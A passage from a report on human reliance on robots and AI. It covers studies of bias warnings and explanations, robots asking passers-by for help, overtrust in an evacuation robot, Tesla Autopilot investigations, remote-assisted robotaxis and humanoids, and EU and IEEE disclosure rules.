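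Goyal and colleagues suggest that people who had the warning and the guide, but no chart, recognised the unfairness but didn't know which predictions to overturn. To see why this matters, suppose a reception robot at a clinic writes down what 100 patients ask for. It gets 30% of requests wrong for the 20 patients with a regional accent and 5% wrong for the other 80. A receptionist can correct any mistake by rechecking the request with the patient.

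| What the robot's maker tells the receptionist | Requests rechecked | Mistakes left among the 80 | Mistakes left among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, at random | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| "This robot may be biased" | 30, at random | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| "This robot often mishears people with this accent" | All 20 with the accent and 10 others | 3.5 | 0 |

Both warnings make the receptionist trust the robot less and recheck three times as many requests. After the general warning, patients with the accent are still six times as likely as other patients to be left with a mistake. The specific warning removes those mistakes with the same amount of work, but every patient with the accent has to answer twice.

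The example also makes both warnings look more useful than they might be elsewhere, because the receptionist can always find out the right answer. Someone judging a loan application can't find out whether the applicant will repay next year, so even if they know the model is biased against women, they may not know which women it has misjudged.

### Fairer results without better corrections

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured whether people corrected an AI's wrong decisions rather than its right ones. They asked 600 people to decide from 14 short biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same advice from the AI. It was wrong six times, and each error matched a gender stereotype, labeling a female professor as a teacher or a male teacher as a professor.

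One group saw only the advice. Another also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". A third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "wife". The highlighting came from two real models, and the researchers chose 14 people for whom both models gave the same answer.

| Result | Advice only | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
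| Fairness rating (1–5) | Not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct decisions | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| Gap between women and men professors wrongly called teachers | 19 percentage points | Larger | 10 percentage points |

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words thought the AI was less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. But they overrode correct advice as well as incorrect advice, so their decisions were no more accurate.

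The gap between women and men still fell by half, because participants wrongly labelled fewer women and more men as teachers. By one common measure, this made the results fairer. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Spreading mistakes more evenly matters if women have been losing most of the opportunities, but it doesn't help a man who now misses a job because of a new mistake.

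The job-related words had the opposite effect, making the AI seem fairer while the gap between women and men grew. The advice was identical, so the difference came only from what people were shown about it. A company could therefore make a biased robot look fair by giving harmless-sounding reasons for its decisions, even true ones.

### When the system is gone

A biased system may continue to influence people after it is removed. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and others in which a model's explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after people lost access to the model's predictions and explanations. The debate study also measured reaction times in a separate task after the robot had finished.

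Neither result shows how long such an effect lasts. The hiring experiment couldn't measure this because everyone did the round without AI first. A better test would measure people's decisions before they used a biased system, immediately after they stopped and again some weeks later. If the effect lasted, former users would keep some of the robot's bias even after a recall or software update fixed the robot.

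### Who should deal with the bias

One objection to warnings is that they move responsibility from the maker to the user. A company that knows its robot mishears some people could print a notice and leave receptionists to deal with the mistakes. The experiments partly support this objection, since people often failed to correct a bias even after a detailed warning.

Employers depend on people to catch such errors. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. But reviewers in their own experiment mostly followed the AI's preferences. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers call for measures aimed at AI systems and their developers, including funding for impact assessments, regulation that covers unintentional harm and incentives to develop responsible AI.

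In a 2005 experiment on conflicts of interest by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A published warning won't make a robot exaggerate, but its maker might feel less pressure to fix a problem it has already disclosed, and users might also correct for the problem too little.

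Sometimes the user's organisation can't fix the bias. Goyal and colleagues point out that it may have access to a model's answers but not to the model itself. Warning the user is then better than saying nothing, although the organisation could also stop using the model for the decisions the model gets wrong.

The main reply to the objection is that disclosure also helps the people affected by the bias. A patient who knows that a robot often mishears their accent can ask to see what it wrote down, or ask for a receptionist instead. These experiments can't test that reply, because the warnings went to people who were judging others. No loan applicant learned about the model's bias or had a chance to object.

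People may need information about bias before they think of objecting to it. Hitron and colleagues cite a study by Bigman and others in which participants judged hiring that favoured men as less discriminatory when an algorithm did it than when a person did. In the debate study, a woman who was given 65 seconds to speak could have made a much stronger complaint if she had a record of both speakers' times, and an even stronger one if she also had the averages for men and women across all debates.

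Being able to complain can also make people feel better without changing the outcome. In *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias*, an invitation to give feedback increased people's sense of control, which was associated with greater willingness to act on the AI's output. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examines how the ability to contest a decision affects perceptions of its fairness. To find out whether contesting works, researchers would also have to count how many affected people challenge a decision, how many wrong decisions are reversed and how long reversals take. To find out whether refusal works, they would have to check whether patients who choose the receptionist get the same service without a longer wait.

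## Robots in use: field studies, incidents and disclosure rules

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested whether a robot that was unsure of the way ahead could get help from passers-by, such as people walking to a lecture. Unlike participants in an experiment, passers-by have not been asked to pay attention to the robot, and they may not realise that it needs anything.

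### Uncertainty behind a peephole

The robot was a white box on wheels, about 60 cm long and 60 cm high, with an "on delivery" sign. Two researchers remotely drove it around a university campus in Sydney and stopped it at a puddle full of leaves. The puddle was always safe to cross, but its reflections can confuse a camera. A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the scene with the puzzling area coloured in, a description of the problem and a request for help. People could answer aloud. One researcher listened over a video call and chose the robot's written replies, and the other drove it on.

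The team deliberately hid the message so that curiosity would draw people in, because bystanders in the lead author's earlier research had found a robot's spoken requests impolite. When few people stopped, the researchers added a flagpole that waved, turned and nodded, and later a two-note beep. The last column below is a rough estimate based on the paper's brief counts of foot traffic.

| Site | Version of the robot | Hours | Times people helped | Passers-by for each time |
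|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | Peephole only | 3.5 | 8 | 190 |
| Sidewalk | With flag | 3 | 6 | 220 |
| Main campus path | With flag | 2.5 | 4 | 1,060 |
| Main campus path | With flag and beep | 3 | 6 | 850 |
| Courtyard | With flag | 3.5 | 5 | 210 |

In 15.5 hours over nine days, roughly 13,000 people passed the robot, and individuals or groups helped it 29 times. The flag made no clear difference. The beep made more people look up, but few of them helped.

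People who helped usually acted sensibly. They looked through the lenses in 27 of the 29 cases, and often inspected the puddle before responding. Most told the robot something like "just keep going", while a few cleared the leaves away or pushed the robot forward.

The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it needed help but left anyway, mostly because they saw it as someone else's property or felt unqualified to help. Three people took the beep as a warning not to bump into the robot. A visible question such as "Is this puddle safe to cross?" might have resolved several of these doubts, though it would have put more pressure on people to respond.

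Yu and colleagues argue that the peephole kept people involved once they had started. They report that two of 29 dropped out, whereas in an earlier study of a robot that asked for directions aloud, only 36 of about 100 encounters ended with directions. The comparison is unreliable because the paper's results section counts the 29 as cases in which people helped, so they can't also be used to work out how many gave up. People who chose to look through the lenses were also already interested, while the talking robot approached people who might not have been.

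In the interviews, ten people said the robot's uncertainty made them trust it more, six said it made little difference and one trusted it less. Some of the extra trust was misplaced. One person thought the robot had "the ability of independent thinking", and five believed that asking for information was part of its training, but researchers were controlling it. The robot relied on the person in this study, whereas studies of reliance usually look at people relying on robots. Since the right answer was always "go", the study can't show how often passers-by would send a robot into real danger. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that bystanders may give bad advice, and that a company whose robots depend on bystanders may be getting free labour.

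### Delivery robots on real streets

In an earlier study of commercial robots, largely the same team analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments on them (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*). In 89 of the videos, the robot's poor communication caused or could have caused confusion.

Fourteen robots in the videos got stuck, and pedestrians helped 13 of them, for example by pushing them or pressing the button at a crossing. This success rate is far higher than the peephole robot's, but it is weak evidence of how often people help in general. Nine of the 13 helpers were filming, and two more knew they were on camera. The researchers also searched for words such as "lost" and "why", which favour videos of robots in trouble.

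The videos are better evidence of how people misread robots. When one robot stopped on an empty sidewalk, the person filming said, "It sees me, so it stopped," though nothing in the video supported this. At an intersection, three of five drivers stopped completely for a robot that showed no sign of crossing. Another driver reversed to make way for a robot that was only waiting. People treated these pauses as signals, although the robots were not standing still to communicate anything.

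Some mistakes affected people who had no part in the delivery. One robot drove under police tape into a crime scene. Another blocked an older woman on a mobility scooter, who had to find a way around it.

Single words on a screen can also leave a lot unexplained. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed a six-month trial of delivery robots in Pittsburgh in 2021. The robots' screens could show "Autonomous", "Help" or "Thank You". People who knew little about the robots made up stories about their purpose, which was hard to guess because the operator had simulated about 1,400 deliveries and residents had ordered only nine. Later in the trial, a person monitored the robots remotely, which passers-by could not have learned from the word "Autonomous".

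The trial also left out much of one neighbourhood, Garfield, which the operator found too difficult for the robots while mapping the area because sidewalks were cracked, blocked or missing. The robots did not go out in heavy rain or snow. A success rate from this trial would therefore describe only the easier streets in good weather, and residents elsewhere would need to know that before relying on the service.

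Weinberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which passers-by were more likely to help a stuck robot if it asked aloud and kept trying to move. This suggests that the peephole robot got less help because it was silent, although a spoken request may annoy people who would rather be left alone.

### Asking the same people every day

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots guided visitors and ran errands for the people they worked among. The robots had no arms and sometimes lost track of where they were. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) tested how often a CoBot should ask a person to mark its position on a map.

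Researchers sent a robot to 12 meeting rooms along an 818-metre route. The robot could ask for help when its estimates of its position were too spread out or implied different next moves.

| When the robot asked | Requests | Time spent waiting for answers | Median uncertainty about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 seconds | 81 cm |
| Estimates spread out and in disagreement | 8 | 64 seconds | 75 cm |
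| Estimates spread out | 25 | 200 seconds | 65 cm |
| Estimates in disagreement | 38 | 304 seconds | 72 cm |
| Either problem | 62 | 496 seconds | 64 cm |

With eight requests for help, the robot finished in 1,653 seconds, slightly faster than the 1,692 seconds it took without help. With 62 requests, it took 2,015 seconds. The 54 extra requests reduced its uncertainty by about 10 cm but added six minutes to the trip. It can therefore be better for a robot not to tell people it is uncertain, if it can resolve the uncertainty by driving a little further.

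Five real visitors then used the robot to get to four meetings. All of them found their rooms, and four said they would use it again, but four thought it asked too many questions. The one who would not use it again said they would if it asked fewer questions. A trial with only five people can only hint at what users will tolerate.

The robots also needed help with things they could never do, such as pressing elevator buttons. For *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people about when a robot should fetch someone from an office. Their stated willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked and how often it asked. If nobody else had been at the elevator, 69% were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if they arrived to find that someone else could have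 helped. The situations were imagined, but the answers suggest that an unnecessary request makes people less willing to respond to the next one.

The university announcement *Carnegie Mellon's CoBot Robots Reach 1,000-Kilometer Milestone of Autonomous Operation* (Spice, 2014) reports that, by November 2014, three CoBots had travelled 1,000 km in three years without researchers following them. Project leader Manuela Veloso said there had not been "a single incident". This is good evidence that a robot that asks for help can work for years in a building where people know it. The announcement doesn't report how often people gave wrong answers or ignored the robots.

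### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Paul Robinette and colleagues, Georgia Institute of Technology, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on overreliance, in which people followed a robot during what seemed to be a real emergency. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", first led each volunteer to a meeting room, making obvious navigation mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

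When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it go wrong. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

Following the robot was sometimes reasonable, since people may assume that a machine labelled as an emergency guide knows where the fire is. But the volunteers had no evidence for this, and half had good reason to doubt the robot's ability to navigate. The experiment, now a decade old, showed that seeing a robot fail may not be enough to make people cautious a few minutes later. It did not test whether a warning from the robot would have changed anyone's mind.

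### What drivers were told before crashes

Names and warnings have also been an issue in investigations of driver assistance systems, which steer and brake but require the driver to watch the road. In March 2018, a Tesla running on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations. It also found that the driver had not responded, probably because of distraction by a phone game and overreliance on Autopilot.

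The car had reminded the driver to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, but it gave no warning of the barrier. The reminder depends on what the driver's hands are doing, so it can appear on an easy stretch of road and be absent before a dangerous one. Like an "I may be wrong" message that a robot gives before every task, it does little to help the driver judge when the car will fail. To warn of the barrier, the car would have had to detect it as a threat, which it did not do.

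A later investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed in April 2024, reviewed 956 crash reports. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes where the agency could judge how long the hazard had been visible, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it.

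The agency concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with few limits on how they could use the system. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, while competitors used words such as "assist". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a ruling that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading.

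These investigations can't show how many crashes the name caused, because they examined only crashes, not the many trips on which drivers used the system safely, and had no comparison group driving the same car under a different name. But drivers see a product's name long before any warning, and if the two conflict, the warning has to correct a belief the company encouraged.

Adding warnings may not be enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to strengthen their alerts and controls. The regulator opened another investigation the following April, partly because some cars had crashed after being updated.

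### Robotaxis and home humanoids

Waymo's driverless taxis show riders a simplified view of nearby vehicles and people, along with the planned route. The display helps riders understand why the car has stopped, but it does not include a confidence figure.

Waymo explained in 2024 that its cars can share their uncertainty with the company's staff by asking remote workers about a confusing situation, such as which lanes are closed. The workers answer the question, and the car continues to drive itself. So "Is a human in control?" has no simple answer, and riders would learn more from a message such as "The car is waiting for advice about a closed lane."

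This arrangement can fail when many cars are uncertain at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo reported that its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals, but some sent requests for confirmation first, and the surge of requests caused delays that added to congestion. A threshold that produces a manageable number of requests on a normal day can produce far too many in an emergency.

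Some home humanoids depend on people more directly. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said owners could schedule sessions in which an employee would control the robot remotely to do chores it had not yet learned. Owners who schedule a session know that a person is controlling the robot, but their guests may not, and guests have as much reason to care who is looking through its cameras.

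Remote control also makes a robot's abilities harder to judge. Suppose a robot succeeds at 60% of chores alone and 95% with a remote operator, and the operator handles half of them. The owner sees a success rate of about 78%, which is too high for the robot alone and too low for the robot with an operator. If the company then withdraws the operator, an owner who relied on that figure will rely on the robot too much. A useful log would record who controlled each task, and the maker would report separate success rates.

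### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to disclose the limits this report covers. Makers of high-risk AI systems must supply instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, what could reduce it, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for specific people or groups. For a robot that detects pedestrians, this could include how often it misses children.

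The information goes to the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system under its own authority. The Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A hospital using a care robot would therefore count as a deployer, but a family using one at home or a pedestrian passing a robot would not. Article 13 also leaves largely open how the information is communicated. For example, a manual can state that a robot performs badly in dim light even if the robot gives no warning when the light fades.

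None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It also changed which law will cover AI in machinery, including industrial robots. The dates below come from the amendment and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

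| Type of high-risk AI | Where the duties will come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as choosing job applicants | AI Act, including Article 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as toys and medical devices | AI Act, including Article 13 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission must write requirements for machinery that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amended articles. The requirements must cover the section that contains Article 13 and the duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Until the Commission adopts the requirements, nobody can say exactly what makers of robots covered by these rules will have to disclose about accuracy or bias.

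The amendment also narrows what counts as a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classing AI in a product as high-risk. Its introductory text excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or assisting the user. According to the law firm Cooley, such functions will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. Software that stops a robot before it hits a child should therefore count as a safety component, but software that only decides how to fold a towel probably won't. The law may not require owners to be given any information about the towel-folding software, even if it often ruins towels.

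Another change could make bias audits easier. A maker needs sensitive data about the people in its tests to measure whether a robot works worse for people of a certain ethnicity or with a certain disability. The AI Act already allowed makers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to the makers and deployers of other AI systems, where the data is strictly necessary. It doesn't oblige every robot maker to audit for bias or publish the results.

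The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, it requires machines that can change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy to respond to people appropriately and to tell operators in an understandable way what they are going to do and why. It doesn't require a robot to state its chance of success. The regulation also excludes many household electrical appliances, so it may not cover every robot sold for use at home.

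According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but only one of those, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required makers of new AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This would cover a talking robot if someone might think a person was speaking through it. It does not address the opposite case, in which people believe a robot is acting alone while a remote employee controls it. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may address that case.

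### Technical standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, has published a voluntary standard on transparency, IEEE 7001. It has separate scales for different groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. Alan Winfield and other members of the working group described a draft in 2021, with five levels for users above a level of no transparency:

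| Level | What a user can get | Example for a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves | A manual with typical tasks and failures |
| 2 | Interactive training | A practice session with simulated mistakes |
| 3 | An explanation of what the system just did | "Why did you stop?" |
| 4 | An answer about what it would do in a given situation | "What would you do if you dropped a glass?" |
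| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user | More detail for a beginner than for an expert |

The fourth level matches the questions that people in the household survey rated most important, which were about potential problems. But a higher level is not always better for reliance, because a robot could explain itself continuously and still be badly calibrated. The scale describes what information people can get, so a buyer would also need test results showing whether that information is accurate.

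IEEE 7003, a companion standard on bias published in 2025, sets out a process in which developers identify who could be affected, check whether their data represents those people, assess the risks and document the results in a "bias profile". This could help a robot maker notice that it has tested speech recognition on only a few accents. But the standard doesn't set one acceptable error rate for all products, so a maker could follow the process, document that its robot works noticeably worse for some people, and still sell it.

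The main safety standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, whose second part covers complete robot installations. The 2025 edition includes requirements for people and robots that share a workspace, such as keeping a safe distance or limiting the force of any contact. It does not cover how a robot should convey its confidence. This omission is defensible if the aim is to prevent injuries, because a limit on force protects workers even if they misjudge what the robot will do, but it does not help them decide whether to check a part the robot has just assembled.
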